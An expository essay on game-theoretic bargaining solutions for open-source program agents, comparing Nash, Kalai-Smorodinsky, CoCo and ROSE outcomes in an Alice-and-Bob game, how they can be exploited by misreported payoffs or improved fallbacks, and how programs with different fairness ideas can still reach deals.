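Suppose one unit of Alice's utility is worth 1 unit of money and one unit of Bob's is worth r. In money, the four outcomes are then (6, 2r) if both cooperate, (0, 4r) if only Alice cooperates, (7, 0) if only Bob cooperates, and (1, r) if both defect.

1. Mutual cooperation has the largest total, 6 + 2r, as long as r is between ½ and 3. Below ½, the outcome where only Bob cooperates has a larger total, and above 3, the one where only Alice does.
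2. In the contest over the difference in payoffs, both players defect at every rate, so the contest is worth 1 − r. Alice's CoCo value is ½(6 + 2r) + ½(1 − r), which is (7 + r)/2.
3. As in the search for ROSE points, S1 is 7 − r and S2 is 4r − 1. Alice's ROSE value is therefore ½(6 + 2r) + ½(8 − 5r), which is (14 − 3r)/2.
4. Bob gets the rest of the total. Dividing by r to return to his own units gives (5 + 3r)/2r under CoCo and (7r − 2)/2r under ROSE.

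Alice gets the same value under ROSE and CoCo when 7 + r = 14 − 3r, which gives r = 1.75. She does better under ROSE below that rate and under CoCo above it. The table also shows the proportional solution with equal gains, measured at the same rate but without payments.

| Rate r | CoCo value | ROSE value | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3.75, 6.5 | 6.25, 1.5 | 2.14, 3.29 |
| 1 | 4, 4 | 5.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
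| 1¾ | 4.38, 2.93 | 4.38, 2.93 | 3.95, 2.68 |
| 3 | 5, 2.33 | 2.5, 3.17 | 5, 2.33 |

Raising r increases Alice's CoCo value and lowers her ROSE value. Under CoCo, the players split their joint gain over mutual defection. Bob's part of that gain is one unit of his utility, so raising r increases the gain's value in money, and Alice gets half of the increase. ROSE also takes into account how much each player could get by exploiting the other, which is 7 for Alice and 4r for Bob. Alice's ROSE value exceeds her CoCo value by ½(7 − 4r), so she prefers ROSE when she could get more by exploiting Bob than he could by exploiting her.

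### What a money rate means

When the players can pay each other, r is how much Bob would pay for one more unit of payoff. If his programmer multiplies all of his payoffs by 10, r falls to a tenth and the deal stays the same. The programs therefore don't need a convention about units, but they do need the same estimate of r. If Alice's program uses a rate of 1 and Bob's uses 1.2, they compute CoCo payments of 2 and 1.9, and both proof searches fail.

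Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A rich Bob might pay three times as much as a poor Bob for the same improvement, even if he cares about it no more. If his wealth raised r from 1 to 3, his CoCo value would fall from 4 to 2.33 in his own units and his ROSE value would rise from 2.5 to 3.17. Using the rate to calculate a payment doesn't commit anyone to the view that a dollar does as much good for one player as for the other, which would be a moral judgment, or at least a large part of one.

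Even people who agree on the comparison can draw opposite conclusions from it. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation over $5 million, which would have changed the lives of Nalebuff's side but was trivial to the other. The other side asked for $4 million, arguing that this would give both sides roughly equal utility. A utilitarian would use the same facts to justify giving most of the money to Nalebuff's side. The same conflict arises in the Alice and Bob game. If r rises above 3, maximizing the total selects the outcome Bob likes best, while equalizing gains moves the target further toward Alice.

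### Exchange rates without money

When the players can't pay each other, the CoCo and ROSE methods take the exchange rate between utilities from the slope of the Pareto frontier at the solution point. This rate is an output of the solution, since the slope depends on which point is chosen.

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argues that bargaining makes differences in utility comparable because it tests how badly people want things. He separates comparisons used to find the largest total utility (efficiency) from those used to find an equitable split. At the Nash solution, the same local exchange rate between utilities serves both aims. For Alice and Bob, that rate is 3.

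The exchange rate of 3 measures how hard Bob is to satisfy at that point, where Alice loses 3 units of utility for each further unit he gains. It doesn't show that a unit of his utility matters three times as much as a unit of hers. It also can't measure how much he cares, because it varies while his preferences stay fixed. In this game, it is 3, ⅔ and ½ at the three ROSE points. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* has an example where two players can spend resources on Bob's goal with diminishing returns. The amount needed to produce another unit for him equals the number of units that the spender has already produced, so his exchange rate rises as they do more for him.

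### Does intensity of preference matter?

A common complaint about the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is that they ignore how much each player cares. Harsanyi gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which most of us would give to the friend who would enjoy it most. If two friends bargained over the ticket using either solution, and neither would get it if they disagreed, they would toss a coin, even if one loved Mozart and the other was only slightly curious.

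One reply is that the ticket is too small a part of what the friends could bargain over. Suppose there is also a ticket to a football match. One friend values the concert at 9 and the match at 1, and the other values them at 1 and 9, each in their own units. If they toss a coin for each ticket, both expect 5. If they bargain over the two tickets together, both rules give each friend the ticket they prefer, worth 9. Scale-free rules therefore take account of how much a person cares about one thing compared with another, and leave out only the comparison between people. For open-source agents, this is a reason to bargain over everything at once, although the programs would have to agree on what that includes.

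Another reply is that the payoffs should already include any concern for the other person. If the curious friend would rather see the Mozart lover go, that preference is part of the curious friend's own payoffs. If neither friend cares about the other, it isn't clear why the curious one should accept less just because the other wants the ticket more. This seems right as a prediction about selfish bargainers, but people who want a fair rule can reasonably remain unsatisfied.

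*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) defends independence of scale as a principle of justice. When two people divide something, neither person's share should depend on how intensely the other wants it, so neither can exploit a partner with a low willingness to pay.

Rachmilevitch also shows that scale-free rules can be useful to someone who thinks utilities can be compared but doesn't trust any particular way of using the comparisons. Three rules that require comparisons are to maximize the total, to equalize the players' gains, and to equalize how far each player falls short of their ideal payoff. For Alice and Bob at an exchange rate of 1, these select (6,2), (3,3) and about (5.13, 2.29). The Nash solution always gives each player at least the lower of their payoffs under the first two rules, and it is the only continuous scale-free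 rule that does. (In a continuous rule, small changes to the game cause only small changes to the result.) The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-free rule with the same guarantee for the last two. Both guarantees hold whatever the true exchange rate is. With three or more players, no scale-free rule provides the first guarantee.

### Normalization

Another way to get a unit is to calculate it from the payoffs. *Range normalization* rescales each player's utilities so their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Alice's payoffs run from 0 to 7 and Bob's from 0 to 4, so one of his units counts as 7/4 of hers. This happens to be the rate at which CoCo and ROSE agree, because both players' lowest payoff is 0.

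Amartya Sen objected that other methods are just as symmetric. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) compares several. These methods give noticeably different rates in the Alice and Bob game when its four outcomes are counted as equally likely.

| What the method makes equal for both players | Rate r | Alice's CoCo value | Alice's ROSE value |
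|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff minus average | 1.56 | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| Best payoff minus worst | 1.75 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Average payoff minus worst | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.06 | 4.53 | 3.92 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

MacAskill and colleagues focus mainly on people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They argue that equally credible theories should have equal influence on decisions, and tentatively conclude that normalizing by variance achieves this best. They object to the method in the first row, for instance, because it gives more weight to a theory with a few terrible outcomes than to its mirror image with a few wonderful ones.

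Normalizing by variance is a problem for programs because the result depends on how someone writes the table. If a programmer lists Alice's option to defect twice, the rate rises from 2.06 to 2.21. Duplicating an option doesn't affect range normalization, but adding a disastrous outcome that nobody would choose can. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to normalize over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by their prior probability, partly because normalizing each decision separately can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. To normalize over all decisions, two open-source agents would have to agree on a probability distribution over every game they might play.

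Normalization also doesn't resolve the complaint about intensity. If Bob's payoffs are ten times as large because he cares ten times as much, normalizing them removes the difference. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets some of the methods as assumptions about willingness to pay. One method assumes that Alice and Bob would, on average, pay the same amount to get the better of two randomly drawn outcomes instead of the worse, which gives a rate of 2. Their real offers might contradict this assumption.

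MacAskill and colleagues note that a normalization can be interpreted as a claim about how utilities really compare, a fair way to weigh them however they compare, or a device for reaching agreement when there is no true comparison. Programs designed only to cooperate need just the device. But it should at least produce deals that both sides would accept, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that normalizing and then maximizing the sum can produce one that a player would reject. In its example, each of two players has an option that is best for them whatever the other does, and if both take it they get (0,0). If only the first player switches, they get (−1,3). The four possible outcomes have the same variance for both players, so normalization leaves their relative weights unchanged. The sum is largest at (−1,3), where the first player loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

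No outcome in this example makes both players better off than (0,0), so a program could avoid the bad deal by rejecting anything worse than its fallback. Even with this check, programs that agreed on a rate and maximized the sum could aim for different outcomes. At a rate of 3, for example, every point on the upper part of Alice and Bob's frontier has the same total, including the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Treutlein's preference for rules that pick an outcome directly therefore seems right for open-source agents too.

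*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* offers an argument for the rule that normalizes by range and then maximizes the sum, much as Peitler proposed. Over a random series of future bargaining problems drawn from a certain class of distributions, this rule gives each person a higher expected utility than any other scale-free rule. A player who expects many such problems might therefore accept a poor result in one of them, but an agent that meets its opponent only once has less reason to do so.

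### What reading the code reveals

Narens and Skyrms argue that even perfect knowledge of another person's preferences doesn't supply a common unit of utility. In their example, Adam and Eve know each other well and want to know whether Adam would lose less by washing than Eve would gain by not having to. Each knows the other's utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, and there is no further fact that would fix the unit. If Narens and Skyrms are right, being able to inspect how the other values things gives open-source agents no advantage over people in finding a common unit.

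Alice's program can read any payoffs written in Bob's program, but their scale is still just a choice of notation, so reading them is not enough to compare Bob's utilities with Alice's.

Harsanyi thinks people can compare their utilities by relying on what they have in common. If the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility from their circumstances, upbringing and genetic make-up, then comparisons between people have a correct answer, even if we often get it wrong. Harsanyi admits that this is difficult when people differ greatly, for example when someone who doesn't enjoy a kind of abstract art has to judge how much others enjoy it. Two programs may have much less in common than any two people, and it is hard to say what would replace the psychological laws in their case.

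Many programs also contain no utility function. FairBot has only a proof search and two possible actions, so its code doesn't show whether its author values mutual cooperation at 6 or at 600. An opponent could try to infer utilities from behavior, but several functions may fit. Suppose Bob's program only ranks the four outcomes in the table. The utilities 4, 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do their squares, 16, 4, 1 and 0. Under the Nash solution, using the squares lowers Alice's payoff from 5 to 4.25 and Bob's probability of cooperating from 0.83 to 0.71. Choices between lotteries would show which version is right, but only if the program makes such choices. Even when a program does contain a utility function, its author may have misstated it.

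### Bargaining without utilities

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, study a mediator with even less information. It knows only the direction in which each agent would most like to change the current proposal. The mediator can estimate this direction by suggesting small changes and asking whether the agent prefers them, which the agent answers with "yes", "no" or "indifferent". A program could query another program's code in the same way, provided the code can rank proposals.

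Gupta and colleagues prove that no method can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from only the directions in which agents want to move. In their example, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first agent has a loss of x² and wants 0, the second has a loss of (x − 1)² and wants 1, and each has a loss of 1 if they disagree. Both solutions select ½. If the first agent's loss is x⁴ instead, each agent still wants to move in the same direction, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. A mediator who sees only directions can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't find the right solution in both.

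Gupta and colleagues' method moves the proposal step by step in the agents' preferred directions, weighting each agent by the distance between the proposal and that agent's favorite outcome. In the example, the two pulls balance at ½ in both cases. The method treats the agents symmetrically and, under certain conditions on the costs, converges to efficient outcomes. In one experiment, ten agents chose positions on a plane. When the researchers squared the costs of half the agents, which preserved the order of their preferences, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted heavily in favor of those agents, while the new method's result stayed balanced.

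However, the method compares distances instead of utilities, and distances also depend on how the options are described. Suppose the agents are choosing the size of a square garden, and x is the length of its side. The method selects a side of ½. If a programmer describes the same gardens by their area, the method selects an area of ½, which means a side of about 0.71. To reach the same result, two programs would have to describe the decision in the same way and, if the process has several possible end points, start from the same proposal.

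The convergence proof also doesn't cover Alice and Bob's game. It requires the efficient outcomes to lie in the interior of the set of possible decisions, but at every efficient outcome of this game at least one of them cooperates with certainty, which puts the decision on the boundary.

The calculation also leaves out the disagreement point. If disagreement lowered the first agent's utility by only 0.1, that agent would reject any x above about 0.32, but the method would still select ½. The mediator could detect this without using utilities by asking each agent whether it prefers the result to disagreement. But the agents would then need another rule to choose among the outcomes that both would accept.

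## How each solution can be exploited

A player can exploit a bargaining solution by changing its inputs so that the target moves in the player's favor. The inputs are the players' preferences, the fallback if talks fail, and the actions available to each player. For example, a player who breaks their own sprinkler changes the available actions. Preferences and fallbacks are easier to manipulate in a program, because its author may only have to change a number.

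### One false number

Suppose Alice submits a program that lists her payoff from mutual cooperation as just over 5 instead of 6. The rest of the table is true, and Bob's program is honest and uses her numbers as given. Both programs compute the target from the false table, but Alice still gets her real payoffs from the result. The calculations below round the false value to 5.

1. *Nash.* Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability q, so her reported payoff is 5q and Bob's is 4 − 2q. The product of the gains, (5q − 1)(3 − 2q), is largest at q = 0.85. Her true payoff is 6 × 0.85 = 5.10.
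2. *Kalai-Smorodinsky.* The false table lowers Alice's ideal payoff from 6½ to 6 and Bob's from 3⅔ to 3.6. Equal fractions of the largest possible gains require (5q − 1)/5 = (3 − 2q)/2.6, so q is about 0.765 and her true payoff is about 4.59.
3. *CoCo.* With payments at an exchange rate of 1, the largest reported total falls from 8 to 7. The zero-sum part is still worth 0, so the value is (3½, 3½). Alice pays Bob 1½ instead of 2 and keeps 4½.
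4. *ROSE.* The largest total falls to 7, while S1 and S2 stay at 6 and 3. The value is (5,2), which the false table already assigns to mutual cooperation. Alice pays nothing instead of ½ and keeps 6.

In each case, Alice understates how much she gains from the agreement, and the rule gives her more to make up for the false shortfall. Bob can do the same. The last column of the table shows what he would gain if Alice were honest and his program valued mutual cooperation at 1½ instead of 2.

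| Solution | Both honest | After Alice's lie | Alice's gain | Bob's gain from his lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5, 2.33 | 5.10, 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.26, 2.58 | 4.59, 2.47 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| CoCo | 4, 4 | 4.5, 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ROSE | 5.5, 2.5 | 6, 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

These numbers don't rank the solutions, because Nash looks the safest when Alice lies and the least safe when Bob does. The size of the lie also matters. If Alice's program reported a value below 5 for mutual cooperation, the largest reported total under CoCo and ROSE would come from the outcome where only Bob cooperates. She would get 7 but pay Bob enough to leave her with only 3½ under CoCo and 5 under ROSE, less than if she had told the truth. Under the other two solutions, she can report a value as low as just over 3½, which brings her true payoff to about 5.36 under each. If she reports less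 than 3½, mutual cooperation is no longer on the reported frontier, and the programs choose a lottery whose true value to her is only about 3.13.

### Lies under any efficient rule

Under every rule that is efficient and treats symmetric games symmetrically, a player can gain by lying in at least one game. *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves this with two games that look identical after one player in each has lied.

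1. In one game, X and Y can choose among outcomes worth (0,1), (0.95,0.95) and (1,0), along with some worse ones. The rule must select (0.95,0.95). Y claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to Y.
2. In the other game, the outcomes are (0,1), (0.55,0.55), (1,0), (0.4,0.6) and (0.6,0.4). The rule must select (0.55,0.55). X claims that the last two outcomes are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to X.
3. Both lies produce the same reported frontier, which runs from (0,1) to (0.95,0.4) and then to (1,0). A rule that sees only the reports must select the same point in both games.
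4. If that point lies above the corner at (0.95,0.4), Y's true payoff in the first game is more than 0.95, so Y's lie paid. If it lies at the corner or below, X's true payoff in the second game is at least 0.6 instead of 0.55, so X's lie paid.

*Lying in negotiations* shows how much a player can gain by lying about its utilities. A liar who knows an honest opponent's utilities can get any outcome that the bargaining solution would select for some possible player in the liar's position, by claiming to have that player's utilities. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the liar can get any outcome that both sides prefer to disagreement.

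Alice can also get nearly all the gain from a deal by misreporting a different number. Suppose her program reports her true payoff for mutual cooperation but values mutual defection at 6.49 instead of 1. The only agreements that now seem to benefit both players give her between 6.49 and 6.5, and both solutions select (6.495, 1.01). When the players can pay each other, she can claim 6.98 for mutual defection, and CoCo and ROSE both give (6.99, 1.01). Under all four solutions, Bob gets barely more than the 1 he could guarantee himself without a deal.

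Bob could also falsely claim that mutual defection is worth 3.6 to him. If both players lie this way, no agreement without payments looks acceptable to both programs, so both defect and get 1. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, concludes that such mutual lying usually has this result, unless one outcome is better for both players than all the others. Armstrong leaves open how much damage small lies do, and whether lying still benefits a player who doesn't know the other's preferences.

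A coin toss in which the winner dictates the outcome resists lies, because each player's report affects only their own choice. In the Alice and Bob game, Alice would choose (7,0) and Bob (0,4), so the average is (3½, 2). That is 1½ less for Alice and ⅓ less for Bob than under the Nash solution. The loser can't have a right to refuse, since the winner's choice would then depend on what the loser claimed about the fallback. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that only variants of this procedure are immune to lies, and that rules which capture more of the gains from trade are more vulnerable to them.

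### Pretending to like risk

Economists have studied a more limited kind of lie, in which players can misstate how they feel about risk but not how they rank the outcomes, because everyone knows the rankings. When two people divide a sum of money, for example, neither can credibly claim to prefer less of it.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the theorem for two people dividing something, where a breakdown leaves both with the worst possible result. A risk-averse player gets most of the available utility from a small share. A larger share would add little, while a breakdown would destroy nearly all of that utility, so both rules give that player less. This is why the risk-averse country in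 the tariff example had to accept a lower tariff.

Under the Nash solution, players gain by appearing less risk-averse than they are. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyzes this for one divisible good. If players may report any attitude from strong risk aversion to risk neutrality, each does best by reporting risk neutrality, whatever the other reports. When both do so, they split the good equally.

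*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) points out that the equal split depends on a ban on claiming to enjoy risk. In its example, two people divide two goods, and the first is more risk-averse. If both are honest, the first gets a third of everything. If both report the least risk aversion the ban allows, the first gets half. Without the ban, the first can get anything from a quarter to a half.

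A player can exploit the Nash solution by lying about their utility, because it always gives each player at least half of their highest reported utility. If a player claims that three quarters of the goods are worth only half as much as all of them, the rule must give that player at least three quarters. Whoever commits to such a claim first has the advantage, since the other player's best response is to report something compatible with it. If both players are too greedy, Gómez's procedure gives everything to the winner of a coin toss.

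Players have more ways to lie when their rankings are also private. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers two people dividing several goods, each of whom may report any increasing utility function that doesn't show a taste for risk. No single report is always best, but the result can still be efficient when players lie. Suppose they started with equal shares of every good and traded at market prices based on their true preferences. With minor qualifications, every allocation they could reach this way is also an equilibrium of the lying game, under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result to people who start with different possessions, but notes that other equilibria can be inefficient.

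These results don't transfer directly to Alice and Bob, because their agreements can include lotteries with an outcome worse than disagreement. At the Nash solution, Bob defects against a cooperating Alice one time in six, which gives her 0 instead of the 1 she gets from mutual defection. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can help a player in this position, who needs better terms to accept the gamble. If Alice's program assigns −2 instead of 0 to being exploited, it becomes more risk-averse, and the Nash solution has Bob cooperate with probability 0.94 instead of 0.83. Alice's true payoff rises from 5 to about 5.63, a larger gain than she made by understating the value of mutual cooperation.

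The theorem is also fragile in the setting it was made for. Rausser and Simon prove that for any bargainer, there is another who gets better terms against every opponent despite being more averse to every risk except those that could end in breakdown or something nearly as bad. Attitudes to the worst outcomes therefore matter far more than general caution, so a liar should focus on misreporting those attitudes.

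*On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) questions the usual explanation. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar, they agree on fixed amounts. The agreement involves no risk, yet their attitudes to risk still affect it. Volij and Winter replace expected utility with a theory in which each extra dollar is worth the same and caution affects how people weigh probabilities. Under the Nash solution, the split between two risk-averse players then doesn't depend on how cautious either of them is. Between two players who like risk, the one who becomes more cautious gets more. The standard result thus depends partly on using one utility function to describe both how much people value money and how they feel about risk.

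### What reading the code changes

Open-source agents have an advantage over ordinary negotiators because some lies are visible in the code. If Alice's program computes the target from one payoff table and makes its other decisions from another, Bob's program can detect the mismatch and refuse to cooperate. It can do the same if Alice's program reads Bob's payoffs before deciding what to claim about its own.

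The most profitable lies depend on knowing the other player's utilities and options, so Alice has to guess if she must fix her numbers before she sees Bob's program. If his payoff from mutual cooperation is really 1.9 instead of 2, her claim of just over 5 makes the reported total about 6.9, and the CoCo rule switches to the outcome where only Bob cooperates, with a total of 7. Alice then gets 3½, but she would have gotten 3.95 by reporting honestly.

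But Alice doesn't need to put a lie in the program, because she can build one that values mutual cooperation at 5 everywhere, with no second table. Its reported preferences are its real ones, but they differ from Alice's, and she chose them for their effect on Bob. An agent that can rewrite itself or design a successor can do the same without a human principal.

Sincere distortion can hurt Alice if her program has other decisions to make. Given a choice between mutual cooperation, which is worth 6 to Alice, and a gamble with a 75% chance of 7 and a 25% chance of 1, the program would take the gamble, even though it is worth only 5½ to her on average. A program that plays one game and then stops never faces that choice, so the distortion does her no harm.

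One proposed remedy is for programs to bargain using the preferences that existed before anyone modified them for strategic reasons. Bob's program would treat Alice's as if it valued mutual cooperation at 6, because mutual cooperation was worth 6 to the person who set the program's value to 5. If every program applied this policy correctly, nobody would gain from building an agent with distorted preferences.

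But a program's code may not show why its author chose a number. Suppose another programmer, Carol, plays in Alice's position and really values mutual cooperation at 5. She and Alice submit identical programs. If Bob's program corrects the 5 to a 6, Carol has to pay 2 under CoCo and keeps 3 instead of 3½. If it accepts the 5, Alice gains from her distortion. Because the two programs are identical, no test based only on the code can get both cases right.

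Evidence from outside the code could help, such as earlier versions, design documents or records of the author's past choices. This seems most promising when agents can inspect each other's entire history, including the systems that built them. Even then, they would need to distinguish a strategic change from an ordinary change of mind. An author who expects an inspection can also make the change before the records begin. When the original preferences belong to a person, there may be no complete record of them.

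*Lying in negotiations* suggests refusing to trade with anyone whose true preferences are hard to discover, or accepting only trades that can't be exploited. This would discourage agents from misrepresenting their preferences, but would also shut out honest newcomers with no history. The paper also suggests hiding one's own utilities, which conflicts with the premise that everyone can read the code. Its third suggestion is to deal with many different partners, because a false preference that exploits one may fail against another. This might protect open-source agents better, since a single program may have to use the same code against many opponents.

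### Improving the fallback

A player can also change the fallback itself instead of misreporting its value. Suppose Alice finds a way to get 2 from mutual defection instead of 1, while Bob still gets 1. Her payoff rises by ½ under Nash, CoCo and ROSE, and by about 0.48 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. She would therefore accept a loss of up to about ½ to get the improvement, even though the programs will cooperate and never use it.

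Bob has the same incentive. If each player gives up 0.4 to raise their own fallback by 1, the CoCo value returns to (4,4), and both are left with 3.6 after subtracting the 0.4. ROSE resists free threats but gives no special protection here, because an alternative that is really better for its owner counts as a legitimate source of bargaining power.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares how much of this spending different bargaining rules lead to. In its model, two agents claim the same land, and each divides their labor between production and weapons. Weapons raise an agent's chance of winning a fight over the land but reduce what there is to share. The agents never fight, because both prefer to divide the land by a bargaining rule they know in advance.

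Anbarci and colleagues compared Kalai-Smorodinsky with a rule that splits the gain over the fallback equally and a rule that makes both agents fall equally far short of their ideal payoffs. When the agents are identical, both do best under the equal-shortfall rule, second best under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and worst under the equal split of the gain. The fallback affects the equal-shortfall rule only through the ideal payoffs, and an agent who buys weapons lowers their own ideal payoff. The ranking may not hold if the agents are very different or the land is unimportant.

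The Nash solution was too hard to compare mathematically, though in simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky. A later analysis, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that the Nash solution always leads to some spending on weapons. When the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other rules can support peace with no weapons.

ROSE also imposes equal shortfall on a bargaining problem when the players' utilities trade one for one, so these results mildly favor ROSE. But the advantage depends on a curved frontier, which in this model comes from diminishing returns to land. On a straight frontier, equal shortfall and equal gains select the same point, and a better fallback is worth the same under either rule.

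Sensitivity to the fallback can also make a player refuse a free benefit. Armstrong's own proposal, the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, divides each player's utility by their largest possible gain and then maximizes the sum, even if this leaves someone worse off than the fallback. Suppose Alice owns 11 units of a resource, Carol owns 10, and each values every unit equally. Alice could gain at most 10 and Carol at most 11, so each unit counts for 1/10 if Alice gets it and 1/11 if Carol does. The rule therefore gives all 21 units to Alice.

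Suppose that before they bargain, someone offers Alice a deal that would give her 1 more unit and Carol 3 more. Both would be richer, but Carol would then own 13 units to Alice's 12, and the rule would give all 25 to Carol, so Alice has to turn the offer down. None of the four main solutions changes the outcome this sharply in this example, but under each of them a player can lose from a change that improves both players' fallbacks if it improves the other player's more.

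An early commitment can solve this problem. If Alice and Carol agree before the offer arrives that their fallback will stay at 11 and 10, Alice can accept and end up with all 25 units. Two programmers could similarly agree to use the mutual-defection payoffs as they stood on a certain date, so that neither would gain in the negotiation by later strengthening their fallback.

Both sides have to make this commitment together, before either knows who will benefit from a change, because a player who commits early and alone can exploit the other. If Alice irrevocably publishes her program before Bob has written his, and hers assigns mutual defection a value of 6.49, Bob can do no better than accept 1.01. Each programmer then has a reason to publish first.

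Fixing the fallback also doesn't stop players from lying about its value. Armstrong shows that a liar has just as much power under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions when an outside party sets the fallback. Alice's claim of 6.49 is already a lie of this kind, since the programs still defect if talks fail and only the value she reports for that outcome is false.

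## When two programs expect different solutions

Suppose Alice's program uses the Nash solution and Bob's uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. Her target is (5, 2⅓) and his is (4.26, 2.58). Neither program finds the proof it needs, so both defect and each get 1. The targets differ by only 0.74 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, but Alice gets at least 3.26 less than she would under either target, and Bob gets at least 1.33 less.

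A programmer who expects this will want a program that can still make a deal with one built on a different idea of fairness. But it is hard to do this without giving the other programmer a reason to adopt whichever idea of fairness benefits them most.

### Compromises that reward bias

Meeting halfway between the two targets gives (4.63, 2.46), which is far better for both players than mutual defection, but it can be exploited. If Alice's program always meets its opponent halfway, Bob does better by submitting a program that treats his ideal outcome, (1, 3⅔), as the fair one. The midpoint is then (3, 3), so he gains more than half a unit by changing one line. Alice has the same incentive. If both programs start from their own player's ideal outcome, they meet at (3¾, 2⅓), which is worse for both players than the midpoint of the honest targets.

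Alice's program could instead try several deals in turn, starting with the Nash solution and moving along the frontier toward Bob's ideal. This fails for a similar reason. Bob's programmer can read the list, or guess it, and submit a program that refuses every deal except the last one.

### Yudkowsky's acceptance rule

A better rule removes the gain from an unfair demand while still allowing a deal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, introduces it with a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gives (3,3) and mutual defection gives (2,2). If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation totals (12,12) and mutual defection totals (8,8).

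Suppose the second player's program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as the first player cooperates in all four. The result would be (9,14), which is better for both than (8,8). Yudkowsky argues that the first player should refuse anyway, because opponents who can see that a player accepts (9,14) will never offer (12,12).

Suppose the second player sincerely believes that (11,13) is fair. Accepting (11,13) would reward players for holding such beliefs, but the first player can accept (10,11), because the second player would have done better by agreeing to (12,12). The second player can also accept (10,11), because it gives the first player less than the 11 that the second considers fair. Both players still get more than 8.

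The rule is that a program accepts less than its fair share only if its opponent also gets less than it would at the outcome the program considers fair. A program could follow this rule with a descending list such as (100,100), (98,99), (96,98), where every step lowers the opponent's payoff, and play the Nash equilibrium only if the programs can't agree on any of these outcomes. An opponent gains nothing by holding out against this list, unlike the list of deals along the frontier.

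The response to an unfair offer has to leave the opponent worse off even after counting their other options. Yudkowsky's example is a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. This doesn't hurt a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

Yudkowsky assumes that each player has some way to identify a fair outcome. Each program can therefore use whichever of the four bargaining solutions its author prefers, and the rule determines what happens when the results differ.

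A randomized version handles take-it-or-leave-it offers. If someone proposes to keep $6 of $10 and the other player thinks an equal split is fair, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would do better offering the equal split. Alice's program could respond the same way if Bob's program rigidly demands the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. Accepting about 84% of the time would hold Bob's expected payoff just below 2⅓ and still give Alice about 3.75. But Bob's program would have to see the result of the random draw, because it cooperates only if it can prove that Alice's program will cooperate.

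### Is a penalty necessary?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed the mildest form of the rule. Each player names a fair outcome and gets the payoff that the *other* player's outcome assigns to them. Alice gets 4.26, her payoff under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and Bob gets 2⅓, his payoff under Nash. The result, (4.26, 2.33), is close to both targets. The players can reach it without a shared coin if Alice cooperates with probability 0.875 and Bob with probability 0.69.

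Players lose more from disagreement when the solutions are further apart. Suppose the players can pay each other at an exchange rate of 1, and each program uses the rule that favors its own player. Alice's program then targets the ROSE solution, (5½, 2½), and Bob's targets the CoCo solution, (4, 4). Armstrong's version gives (4, 2½), a total of 6½ out of a possible 8. One way to get this result is for both to cooperate three quarters of the time, with Alice paying Bob 1, and defect otherwise. Each player gets 1½ less than their own program's target, but the total is still more than three times the total from mutual defection.

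This outcome falls short of the frontier, but a result in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) implies that unexploitable programs can't do better. Suppose that two Kalai-Smorodinsky programs are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two Nash programs. If Alice's Nash program got more than 4.26 against Bob's Kalai-Smorodinsky program, she would gain by switching to it from her half of the Kalai-Smorodinsky pair, so that pair would not be an equilibrium. The same argument applied to the Nash pair shows that Bob can't get more than 2⅓. This upper limit is Armstrong's point. A program that does better against a wider range of opponents must give some of them a reason to exploit it.

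The commenters disagreed about whether the rule also needs a penalty. Under Armstrong's version, Bob's payoff depends only on what Alice's program considers fair. If his program named (1, 3⅔), he would still get 2⅓ but Alice would fall to 1, so his own payoff gives him no reason to choose either way. One commenter worried about "pirates", meaning agents that choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. A small penalty stops pirates, but a larger one may be needed for any agents that would give up a little of their own payoff to hurt others.

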